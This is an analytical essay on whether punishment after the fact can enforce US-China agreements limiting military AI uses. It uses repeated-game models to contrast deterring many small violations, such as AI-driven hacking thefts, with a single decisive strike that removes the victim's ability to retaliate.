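# Punishment After the Fact in AI Agreements: Deterring Many Small Violations and One Decisive Act

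## How states enforce an agreement when no court can compel them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about which AI systems they will build or what they will use them for. Courts and police can enforce a contract between two companies, but there is very little outside enforcement of a treaty between major powers. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto either step. If these two governments agreed to forbid certain uses of AI, they would have to enforce the ban themselves. One way is to trace violations after they happen and punish the violator. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of violation.

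Suppose two rival states sign a ban on AI agents that break into foreign computer networks, but one of them keeps using such an agent for minor intrusions. The agent copies a trade delegation's emails one month and some drawings from a shipyard a few weeks later. Each theft is worth something to the thief but leaves the victim's economy, alliances and armed forces intact. Each theft is a small violation, meaning a breach with a limited gain that leaves the other parties able to punish it.

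Suppose instead that the state obeys the ban for years, then breaks it once. Its AI system enters the rival's military command network and within hours disables the forces the rival would need to strike back. This is a decisive act, a single breach whose success removes the victim's ability to punish or gives an advantage that punishment cannot cancel. Specialists disagree about whether any AI system could do this. The case still matters because a threat of sanctions that is enough to deter the shipyard thefts may not deter a government that expects its victim to be helpless.

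### Punishment, denial and the steps between a breach and a penalty

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence combines credible threats with assurances to keep an adversary from an unwanted act. For deterrence to work, the adversary must understand and believe the threat. The threat must also be to something the adversary values, so the deterring state must know what that is. And the adversary must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies.

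States can deter an act by punishment, which means threatening a penalty afterwards, or by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed. Against the hacking agent, the victim could threaten sanctions, which is punishment, or patch its networks and keep the shipyard drawings offline, which is denial. Against the disabling strike, denial might mean dispersing forces and keeping backup command links that no network intruder can reach. Good defences work even when nobody can identify the attacker, whereas punishment leaves the act possible and works only if the attacker expects a penalty.

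That belief depends on four steps. The victim has to detect that something has happened, and then attribute it, which means establishing who did it well enough to justify a response. The victim's government then has to decide to respond, although responding usually does it some harm too. Finally, the penalty has to hurt the violator. A weakness at any step weakens the whole threat. If a victim detects 80% of intrusions, attributes 80% of those it detects and responds to 80% of those it attributes, the violator faces a penalty for only about 51% of its intrusions. A penalty that would do it 100 units of harm then counts as about 51 when it decides whether to go ahead. The victim can threaten something harsher to compensate, but only up to a point, since few people would believe a threat of war over some drawings.

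Attribution is harder for a ban on AI uses than for an ordinary hacking case. Investigators may be able to show which state broke into the shipyard but not that it used an AI agent rather than human hackers with ordinary software, whom the ban does not cover. Lonergan points out that AI systems are opaque, which complicates any definition of a deliberate violation. Private firms build most of the tools, so a government can also blame a company. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects to be blamed for intrusions it did not commit has less reason to hold back.

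Even so, Lonergan thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI than its development. If a use is banned, the victim of a violation can at least point to a specific event. To deter development, a state must specify the future system it wants to prevent and recognise when a rival is close to having it. If everyone expects that system to bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no penalty large enough to deter the rival.

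States already use these penalties in other disputes. The mildest is to suspend cooperation, for instance by halting scientific exchanges or a trade negotiation. The law of treaties also lets an injured party suspend a treaty after a serious breach. Sanctions go further and cut the violator off from goods, markets or money, at some cost to the imposing state's exporters and banks. A victim can also match the violation and send its own hacking agent into the violator's networks. The violator then no longer benefits from the victim's restraint, but little of the ban may remain. Force, such as a strike on the data centre that runs the agent, carries a risk of war that hardly any government would accept over a small violation.

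Proposals for AI agreements rely on the same kinds of penalties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI systems, and identifies two accounts of enforcement in earlier work. In one, a breach leads to sanctions or referral to the Security Council, as with most treaties. In the other, the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt a rival's AI development by withholding its key. Withholding a key would be closer to denial than to punishment, because it would stop the forbidden work itself. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, and concludes that material penalties would then do little to constrain the great powers. States would have reason to comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

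### Why a promise can hold without a court

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why reputation can support a treaty between rivals better than one might expect.

In a single round of the hacking case, each state either keeps the ban or breaks it. Each gains some stolen files by breaking it, whatever its rival does, so both break it. If each loses more to the rival's intrusions than it gains from its own, both end up worse off than if both had complied. Signing a promise beforehand does not change this, because neither state has anything further to lose by breaking it.

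In a repeated game, the same parties face the same situation again and again, and can see and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Each state can therefore make its next move depend on the rival's last one. A state following a trigger strategy cooperates until it sees a violation, then punishes the violator. In the harshest version, the punishment never ends. Milder versions return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds, or once the violator has made amends. If the rival follows such a strategy, a state that gains the shipyard drawings through a violation loses the rival's restraint for many later rounds.

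The weight of those later rounds depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With a yearly δ of 0.9, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 today if it arrives next year and 81 if it arrives in two years. With a δ of 0.5, the figures are 50 and 25, and the same benefit five years away counts as about 3. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will break off. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or a government that expects war, may therefore care little about a penalty that arrives in two years.

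A state has a reason to keep its promise when the losses it expects from later punishment, discounted in this way, exceed what it would gain by cheating now. This incentive doesn't depend on a judge or police force. The punishing state also needs a reason to carry out a penalty that hurts it too, and that reason can also come from expected future losses, because if it lets one breach pass, it can expect more.

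These means of enforcement work only while the parties still need something from each other. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, but treats those continued gains as uncertain. A state that could soon do without its trading partners would have less to fear from their disapproval.

The threat to withhold future cooperation is also weaker when both sides know when the agreement will end. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round this way, because there is no next round. Both sides can foresee this, which weakens the threat in the round before, and in each earlier round in turn. Finke gives a practical example, in which AI developers who are confident that a fixed-term treaty will lapse use its final stretch to prepare for a burst of development. A disabling strike is even harder to deter this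 way, because the attacker chooses which round will be the last.

### Watching an act and tracing it afterwards

A trigger strategy requires some way to detect violations. Governments can monitor activity as it happens, or they can wait for signs of harm and trace them to their source.

Monitoring requires a lot from the state being monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways one government could check another's compliance. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. A data centre could keep a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier could re-run part of that work on computers that both sides trust. Secure processors attached to the chips could save snapshots of the chips' memory to compare with the declared work.

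A ban on uses is especially demanding here. Using an AI system means running a trained model, which is called inference and takes far less computing power than training. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitors would have to know about every copy of the model and watch all of them. For the hacking agent, that could mean letting a rival see into an intelligence service's computers.

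Some of the methods in the survey would limit what the monitors learn. Certain chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both parties have approved and reveals sensitive data to neither. But Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they covered needed years of research and development before use. They also argued that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. This could allow verification to start sooner, but it would require more inspectors in more buildings.

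Tracing requires much less cooperation from the suspect. In the shipyard case, most of the evidence is on the victim's own machines, including the access logs, the list of copied files and any malicious code left behind. Intelligence services can look for the rest without anyone's permission. Neither signatory has to declare where its chips are or give foreigners access to its models, so the two governments can agree on a ban without first settling what access to allow. This is a considerable attraction for states that distrust each other and guard their AI systems closely. Secrecy can still be a problem, because a government that wants its allies to join in sanctions may have to reveal how it knows who was responsible.

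Tracing a violation may take weeks or months, and the investigation starts only after some harm has been done. If the thefts took place in January and the sanctions arrive in June, the violator is still punished, though the victim loses a few more drawings in the meantime. A victim of the disabling strike might also learn in June who had attacked it, but have no means left to respond.

### Where US-China talks on AI stand

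As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced arrangements for talking about AI, but no ban with penalties attached. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. By mid-November, neither government had said what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, US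 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, describing an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would be a rule about the use of AI, and the nearest thing so far to the kind of ban discussed here. The account from China's state news agency contains only Xi's broader call to keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong, 2026). A year earlier, Lonergan had observed that the two countries struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

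## The view that later punishment can restrain repeated small violations

Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the prospect that a rival will stop holding back is enough to deter small violations, even if the rival traces few of them and takes years to respond.

### The compliance condition

Suppose each state gets a payoff of 3 in every period in which both keep the ban. A state that breaks the ban while its rival keeps it gets 4 in that period, then 1 in each period in which the rival punishes it. The numbers are made up, and only the gaps between them matter. Compared with keeping the ban, a violation raises the state's payoff by 1 for one period, and punishment lowers its payoff by 2 in every period it lasts. A period can be any length, but a year is convenient.

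Each state would also get 1 if there were no ban and both hacked freely, so the punishment is to act as if the ban no longer existed. The economist James Friedman studied threats of this kind in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). His result, as the theorists Fudenberg and Maskin describe it, starts from an equilibrium of a single round, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. If the players prefer another outcome, they can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently after any breach. The threat is credible because, once the rival has returned to hacking, a state that kept to the ban alone would get less than 1.

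The players also have to be patient enough, and the payoffs determine how patient. A payoff of x in every period from now on is worth x + δx + δ²x and so on, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). Compliance is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ). A violation brings 4 now and 1 in each later period, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. A government will therefore comply if it gives next year's payoff at least a third of the weight it gives this year's. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, make the same comparison for games with any number of players and payoffs that change over time.

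So far the victim has caught every violation. Suppose instead that it traces each one with probability q, and that a violator it fails to trace goes on getting 3. A violation still gains 1 now. With probability q it also costs 2 in every later period, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The state complies if

1 ≤ 2qδ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 18q, so a q of 1/18, or 5.6%, is enough. A state that plans to cheat every year does no better than one that cheats once, because it faces the same expected loss each time.

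In this formula, q has to account for every step from detection to response. The 51% in the earlier example would deter any state with a δ of 0.5 or more.

Tracing may also be slow. Suppose punishment is certain but begins only L periods after the first violation, and the violator gets 4 in every period until then. Its total is worth 4(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L/(1 − δ), and compliance is at least as good if δ^L is 1/3 or more. At δ = 0.9, this holds for delays of up to ten periods. If the violator cheats only once, compliance is at least as good for delays of up to 28 periods.

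| Discount factor (δ) | Lowest tracing probability that deters, if punishment starts in the next period | Longest delay that deters, if punishment is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 1 period |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 period |
| 0.7 | 21.4% | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 10 periods |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 21 periods |

An investigation of January's shipyard thefts that ends in June is well within most of these limits. If tracing is slow as well as unreliable, the victim has to trace a slightly larger share of violations. At δ = 0.9, if punishment for a single violation arrives five periods later, that share is 8.5% rather than 5.6%. The violator's patience makes a much larger difference. Against a leader with a δ of 0.5, the victim has to trace half of all violations and respond at once.

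### Why the margins are wide

The main reason is that the gain is small. The drawings are worth half of what the thief loses in one period of punishment, and the punishment can continue for many periods because both states survive the theft and still have something to offer each other. The required q rises in proportion to the gain, so for a violation worth ten times as much, the victim would have to trace 56% of cases at δ = 0.9.

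Governments and officials can disagree about whether a given military gain is small. An analysis published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI traces much of the Cold War quarrel over verification to this question. Some officials held that marginal changes hardly matter when both sides already have large arsenals, while others saw lasting value in even a slight superiority. A government that held the second view would put the gain from a violation well above 1. Inspections can reduce the gain as well as catch violators, because a violator that has to hide its work from inspectors may get less out of it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts both effects.

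The victim can also tolerate some mistakes. If it misses a theft, it loses a few drawings and can watch for the next one. A false accusation does more harm under Friedman's permanent punishment, because each state would lose 18 in present value. But the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. If the victim traces every violation, one period is enough, because at δ = 0.9 the violator loses 1.8, which exceeds its gain of 1. If the victim traces half of them, two periods are enough. Each side then loses about 3.4 from a mistaken punishment before both return to the ban.

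Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed how simple the best punishments can be. Players might in principle need a different response to every possible offence and every possible history. Abreu proved that one punishment per player is enough. The others impose it after any breach by that player, however large or small, and if the player resists the punishment, they start it again from the beginning. (A flat penalty has a drawback when the offender could go on to do something worse, which is one reason to consider graded penalties.)

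Abreu's idea also gives the victim a reason to punish. Under Friedman's punishment, the victim's payoff falls from 3 to 1 along with the violator's, so both would gain by calling the punishment off. Suppose instead that the two states agree in advance that after a violation, the violator must keep the ban for one period while the victim may ignore it. If a state gets 0 when it keeps the ban while its rival breaks it, the violator gets 0 for that period and the victim gets 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by forgiving. Both then return to 3. If the violator hacks during its period of punishment, the period starts again. With these payoffs, any state with a δ of at least 1/3 will accept the penalty when it is due, and will prefer not to incur it. Real governments are unlikely to sign an agreement that permits hacking, but compensation or a trade concession could serve the same purpose.

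None of this guarantees compliance. Benoît and Krishna (1996) point out in a survey of such theorems that when players care enough about the future, the set of possible equilibria is typically almost unrestricted. Permanent hacking by both sides is also an equilibrium. The threat of punishment can deter violations only if the two states expect each other to comply and agree on what counts as a breach. People seem to respond to the incentive, at least in the laboratory, where Pedro Dal Bó found more cooperation when a game was more likely to continue.

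### Iklé's objection that victims may not punish

The calculation assumes that a victim that traces a violation will respond to it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was the weak point. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", written when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban and most of the debate concerned how to detect secret tests. A government that is sure to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

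*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's reasons for expecting injured states to let violations pass. The injured government may see its long-term policies as more important than answering a past breach. World opinion puts little lasting pressure on the violator because people soon forget. An international organisation might help keep up the pressure, but the violator can exploit the organisation's weaknesses. A serious military response requires what Iklé called a double sacrifice, in which the victim spends more on defence and also risks a faster arms race. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) quotes Iklé's further warning that democratic governments might find it politically hard to react at all.

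In 1936, for example, the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British measurements showed that the ship exceeded the limit in the Washington Naval Treaty by at least 10%. The evidence was very strong, but as Ranger recounts, the British government was trying to improve relations with Italy and bring it into a new naval treaty. After much discussion, it let the matter drop.

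Something similar happened after the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement that banned a class of ground-launched missiles. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2014), a research institute, argued against hasty retaliation because the treaty still brought stability to Europe. It recommended better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe instead, which would deny Russia some of the benefit of the violation. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took no public action. The United States left the treaty in 2019, about five years after the accusation.

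Holding back in such cases may be sensible. If the violation harms the victim less than losing the rest of the treaty would, ending the treaty is a poor response. But the violator can work this out too, and may therefore expect the victim to hold back.

Iklé was also doubtful about responses that only restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement. To the violator, he wrote, they mean "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator comes out ahead if nobody reacts, and is no worse off than without the agreement if somebody does. Friedman's punishment is exactly this return to life without an agreement, but he and Iklé differ on how much the violator values the agreement. In the example, a state gets 3 under the ban and 1 without it, so it loses 2 every period if the ban ends. Iklé had in mind a violator that signed for show, or to hold its rival back, and that gains little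 from mutual restraint. For such a state the two payoffs are close together, so the victim has to threaten something worse than the end of the agreement.

The historical record gives Iklé a good deal of support. Roberts, writing forty years after him, found few cases in which other states had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country. Koch and colleagues examined four long disputes, over German rearmament after 1919, a Soviet radar, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme. They concluded that unequal stakes and resolve may matter most, because the violator usually cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. They concede that their sample is skewed, since they chose only cases in which somebody cheated. It is also skewed towards large violations. Most of the disputes concerned whole weapons programmes, which offer a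 violator much more than some shipyard drawings would, and the leaders of Iraq and North Korea connected theirs with the survival of their regimes.

The Soviet radar is the exception among the four. In 1983 the United States found it under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. In November 1987 Ranger cited it as proof that Washington would do nothing about a clear violation. But US governments insisted on complete dismantlement for more than six years, and in September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to it. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, though they doubt whether it would have worked without the change of leadership in Moscow. They also note that America's allies were sceptical that the violation was serious and would probably have wavered if they had been parties to the treaty.

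The compliance condition can hold even if the victim is often reluctant to punish. At δ = 0.9, a victim that traces half of all violations needs to punish only one in nine of those it traces. This works only if the violator can't predict which violations will be punished, and Iklé's reasons for not punishing tend to apply in the same way each time. A government that has let five thefts pass for the sake of a trade negotiation will probably let the sixth pass while the negotiation continues. A rival that understands this can keep its violations below the level that provokes a response. The effective q for those violations is then close to zero, however good the investigators are.

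One remedy is to take the decision to punish away from the victim, who may be reluctant to impose a penalty. In the scheme that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, each player may pay a refundable deposit to a neutral intermediary in every period. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, unless the player has broken the agreed pattern of play. The scheme works even when everyone knows which round will be the last. It requires an intermediary that both sides trust to follow the refund rule, and a clear finding that a breach occurred. China and the United States would struggle to agree on an intermediary or on whether there had been a breach.

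### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

North Korea has kept stealing cryptocurrency for years even as American investigators have named it as the thief. Fortune (2026) reported that the country took a record $2 billion in digital assets in 2025, including $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in one operation. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within about two days. It had already blamed the same hacking group, which it calls TraderTraitor, for the Bybit theft and for taking nearly $300 million from the company KelpDAO in April. According to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), losses from suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 exceed $13 billion, and the average loss per attack has more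 than tripled.

These thefts don't breach a mutual ban of the kind discussed here, but they are repeated, limited and traceable. Attribution has not stopped them, although the figures in the table imply that a q this high should deter almost anyone.

The compliance condition does not predict deterrence in this case, however, because it also depends on what the violator has to lose. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, which the UN Security Council imposed over its nuclear and missile programmes, so ending the thefts would not lift them. In the terms of the example, North Korea gets roughly 1 whether it steals or not. A theft adds its proceeds to that, and the expected loss is q times almost nothing. Even if investigators trace every theft and δ is 0.9, a violation that gains 1 is worthwhile unless the punishment takes away at least 1/9 in every later period. Similarly, *A note on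 Abreu (1986)* (2005) summarises Abreu's analysis of colluding firms as showing that the limit on cooperation depends fundamentally on how severe a punishment the members can credibly threaten.

The thefts also make the existing penalties less painful. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US officials worry North Korea uses stolen assets to evade sanctions and obtain foreign currency. US agencies describe the thefts as a major source of money for its weapons programmes. So far the more useful response has been to reduce what North Korea gains. Blockchain security experts told Greig that about $3 billion of the Binance money had been frozen within days. The freeze may hurt North Korea less than it seems to, because TraderTraitor, according to one researcher, typically sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers straight away, and they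 then bear the risk of a freeze.

Other states would have to start cooperating with North Korea before they could deter the thefts by threatening to stop. They tried this with its nuclear programme in a 1994 agreement, which promised North Korea energy and economic benefits in return for keeping its nuclear commitments. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States learned of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea stood to lose the benefits, but it evidently valued them less than what it hoped to gain from nuclear weapons.

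China and the United States have far more to withdraw from each other, including trade, investment and scientific exchange. The victim would hardly put a trade relationship at risk over a few stolen drawings, but a smaller penalty can deter the thefts. If the victim traces half of them, a penalty worth a little over twice the thief's gain is enough, provided that it punishes every theft it traces.

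## The view that punishment cannot deter an act that removes the punisher

China and the United States can threaten each other with lost trade and renewed hacking only while both can carry out the threat. A state that launches a disabling strike on its rival's forces hopes to remove that ability. If it expects to succeed, it has little reason to fear what the victim would otherwise have done later.

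### The decisive-act condition

In the hacking example, a state gets 3 in each period when both sides keep the ban and 1 in each period when its rival punishes it. Now suppose one state can attempt a decisive act that succeeds with probability s. If the act succeeds, the state gets 8 in that period and every later one, because its rival can no longer hack back, compete with it or refuse its terms. If the act fails, the rival knows who was responsible and starts punishing at once, so the state gets 1 in every period from then on.

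On average, the attempt pays 8s + (1 − s) per period, while compliance pays 3. To find what each is worth over the whole future, one divides both by (1 − δ), which doesn't affect which is larger. The state therefore complies if

3 ≥ 8s + (1 − s),

so s can be at most 2/7, or about 29%. A government that puts its chance of success at one in four will comply, and one that puts it at one in three will attack, whatever their discount factors.

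The shipyard thief gains now and is punished later, so its patience matters. A decisive act changes the attacker's payoff to 8 or to 1 straight away, and the new payoff lasts. A government that gives more weight to the future gives more weight to both of these outcomes and to the outcome of not attacking, all in the same proportion, so its patience doesn't affect whether it attacks.

Tracing a successful attack does not help either, because the victim can no longer respond. The condition therefore does not depend on how quickly or accurately the victim investigates such an attack. Tracing failed attempts is still useful. If the victim identifies only half of the attackers that fail, and the others go on getting 3, the limit on s falls from 2/7 to 1/6. Better investigation can raise the limit back to 2/7 but no higher.

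The limit on s falls as the prize grows. If success pays W per period instead of 8, the limit is 2/(W − 1), so a prize of 4 gives a limit of 67% and a prize of 21 gives 10%. Other governments could shrink the prize by punishing the attacker on the victim's behalf, for instance by refusing to trade with it. To deter an attack that is certain to succeed, they would have to cut the attacker's payoff to 3, which is what it got under the ban.

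The refundable deposits that Salizzoni and colleagues propose could also outlast the victim's defeat, because a neutral intermediary holds the money. But the intermediary would have to be out of the attacker's reach, and the deposit would have to be at least as large as the attacker's expected gain. At δ = 0.9, an attack that is certain to succeed is worth 50 more than compliance, whereas a theft gains the thief 1.

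### Why patience can make things worse

So far an attempt has cost the attacker nothing unless it fails. Suppose instead that any attempt costs 10 at the outset, because trade collapses for a while and the attacker damages some networks that it uses itself. Compliance is then at least as good if

10(1 − δ) ≥ 7s − 2.

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the attempt beats compliance in each period, which is 1.5 at s = 0.5. To a government with a δ of 0.5, a permanent gain of that size is worth 3 today, so the government will not give up 10 for it. The gain is worth exactly 10 at δ = 0.85 and 30 at δ = 0.95. A government therefore attacks if, and only if, it is patient enough to have a δ above 0.85.

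The opposite happens with small violations. At δ = 0.9, a victim can deter the shipyard thefts by tracing fewer than 6% of them, because the thief cares about the years of restraint it would lose. With the same δ, that government would launch the disabling strike at even odds, since it also cares about the years of advantage it might win.

The victim could threaten a heavier penalty for failure, such as a blockade or a war. The penalty applies only if the attack fails, so it deters less as s rises. At s = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, the attacker would have to expect a payoff of −32 in every period after a failed attack. That is 35 below its payoff from compliance, whereas the end of the ban would lower its payoff by only 2.

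| Chance of success (s) | Highest δ at which the state complies, if failure pays 1 | Payoff per period after failure that deters at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1 is low enough |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | −5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | −32 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | −392 |

A penalty for failure cannot deter an attack that is certain to succeed. Lowering s, the attack's chance of success, deters far more than raising the penalty. At δ = 0.9, if the victim's defences cut that chance from 90% to 43%, no penalty is needed other than the end of the ban.

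Each government can do this calculation, and each may suspect the other of doing it. A state that expects its rival to attack has less to lose by attacking first. Suppose a state with a δ of 0.9 sees a 5% chance each year that its rival will disable it and leave it with nothing, and that this danger would continue if the state attacked first and failed. Compliance is then worth about 21 instead of 30, and the limit on s falls from 43% to about 33%. The suspicion has this effect even if the rival never planned an attack.

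### Models in which the winner eliminates the loser

Economists use "the shadow of the future" to mean the influence of expected later dealings on present choices, and they usually expect a longer shadow to help cooperation. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that it can do the opposite. In their model of conflict over time, rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources could grow faster, when they start with more resources and when conflict is more effective. Growth probably matters for much the same reason as patience, since a lead won today is worth more if the economy will be much larger later. If governments expect AI to speed up growth, they have more reason to fight over who controls AI.

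That model does not let the rivals settle. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) adds that option. In its model, two rivals compete for a prize in every period and must spend on arms to keep their claim to it, whether they fight or settle. They cannot make binding promises to disarm. A war destroys part of one period's prize. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

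The rivals can pay each other for peace, so they settle whenever peace leaves more for the two of them together. War costs them the amount it destroys, D, and they lose it only once. Peace costs them their arms spending, e₁ and e₂, in every later period. They settle if

δ(e₁ + e₂)/(1 − δ) ≤ D.

If two rivals each spend 30 on arms and a war destroys 30, they settle only when their patience, δ, is 1/3 or less. By coincidence, a state whose rival catches every violation keeps the hacking ban only when δ is above the same 1/3. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 would make the hacking ban hold but would also lead these two rivals to war.

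In a trigger strategy, both sides disarm and each threatens to rearm if the other does. McBride and Skaperdas reject this remedy for this setting because a loser that no longer exists cannot punish anyone. They see no contradiction with the standard theory, which assumes that both parties survive to the next round.

When the rivals can choose how much to arm, patience also leads them to spend more on arms. If half of the period's prize survives a war, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending, because victory is worth about twice as much. The main result also holds in an earlier version of the model, in which a rival drops out only after losing a series of battles.

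The result depends on the war being brief and the victory lasting. If arms spending stayed at 30 each but a war reduced the prize by 60 in every later period as well as in the period of the fighting, the rivals would settle at any δ. A victim that kept enough weapons to retaliate could do such lasting damage.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that hopes of lasting dominance help explain why some wars go on so long. The First World War continued after trench warfare had set in on the Western Front, even though governments by then knew how evenly matched they were and how destructive the fighting was. Hopes of lasting dominance are a plausible explanation, but governments had other reasons to keep fighting, and we can't tell from this example how much each one mattered.

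McBride and Skaperdas solved their model only for strategies that depend on the current situation, so a country's past behaviour could not affect how its rival treated it. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) uses assumptions more favourable to threats of punishment. In its model, two countries contest a resource in each period. They choose how much to arm, see each other's choice, and then settle or fight. Occasionally, the winner of a war can eliminate the loser at a fixed cost, and both countries know when this opportunity has arisen. The paper also assumes that diplomacy always finds the best arrangement the two countries could sustain.

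When countries have no opportunity to eliminate each other, the usual threats let those with a δ of at least 2/3 live in peace without any arms, even if fighting would destroy nothing. If elimination is possible and permanent, very patient countries cooperate only until the opportunity arises, then arm heavily and fight a single war. The winner keeps the resource from then on.

A high cost of elimination can prevent this, but the cost has to rise with patience, because a sufficiently patient country would pay any fixed cost. A country that arms even slightly against a disarmed rival is certain to win. If war destroys a fifth of the period's resource, disarmed peace lasts only if eliminating the loser costs at least 4.8 times the value of one period's resource at δ = 0.9, 9.8 times at δ = 0.95, and almost 50 times at δ = 0.99. If the cost is a little below these levels, the countries can still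 avoid war by arming whenever elimination becomes possible. In some cases they are better off accepting war, because deterring it would take so much spending on arms.

The prospect of a decisive opportunity can also weaken cooperation before the opportunity arrives. Caro-Burnett and colleagues found that as such opportunities become more likely, countries may have to hold more arms even in periods when elimination is impossible. They have fewer years of cooperation to lose, so the threat of ending it deters them less. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way if its members believed a decisive system was coming, even before anyone had one.

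The conclusion changes if elimination is only temporary. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite Napoleon, who returned from exile on Elba within a year. When a defeated country has some chance of recovering in each period, very patient countries can again sustain disarmed peace, because the winner expects to be punished later.

In the hacking example, suppose that success is worth 8 per period to the attacker until the victim recovers, that the victim has a 10% chance of recovering in each period, and that it then punishes the attacker permanently. If an attempt involves no upfront loss, a state with even odds of success complies when its δ is at least 0.88. At a δ of 0.97, it complies even if success is certain. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how long the victim stays helpless. If it can rebuild its command network in three months, the attack may not be decisive. Attribution matters here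 too, because a victim that recovers needs to know whom to punish.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked how far two such rivals could safely disarm. In the simplest model in his draft *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), each state can add one unit of arms per period, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as its rival. Patient states that want each other's territory build up until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other did nothing. Fearon calls adding that extra unit a "break out". In arms control, breakout means a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, meant to finish before others can respond.

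If an attacker needs m times its rival's units to win, the states stop building at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). When an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, one unit each is enough. At 1.5 to one they need three each, and at 1.1 to one they need eleven. If the smallest lead is enough to win, they never stop building. Poor monitoring also raises the number they need, because it gives a state time to build more before its rival reacts. At 1.5 to one, if a state could add three units unnoticed, the safe level would rise from three units each to seven.

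So an agreement that reduces both sides' arms below the safe level creates an incentive to attack, and threats of later punishment won't remove that incentive if the loser is eliminated. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) explains that states can agree to compete less over arms, but only to the point where attacking would become worthwhile. He calls this limit a "war constraint".

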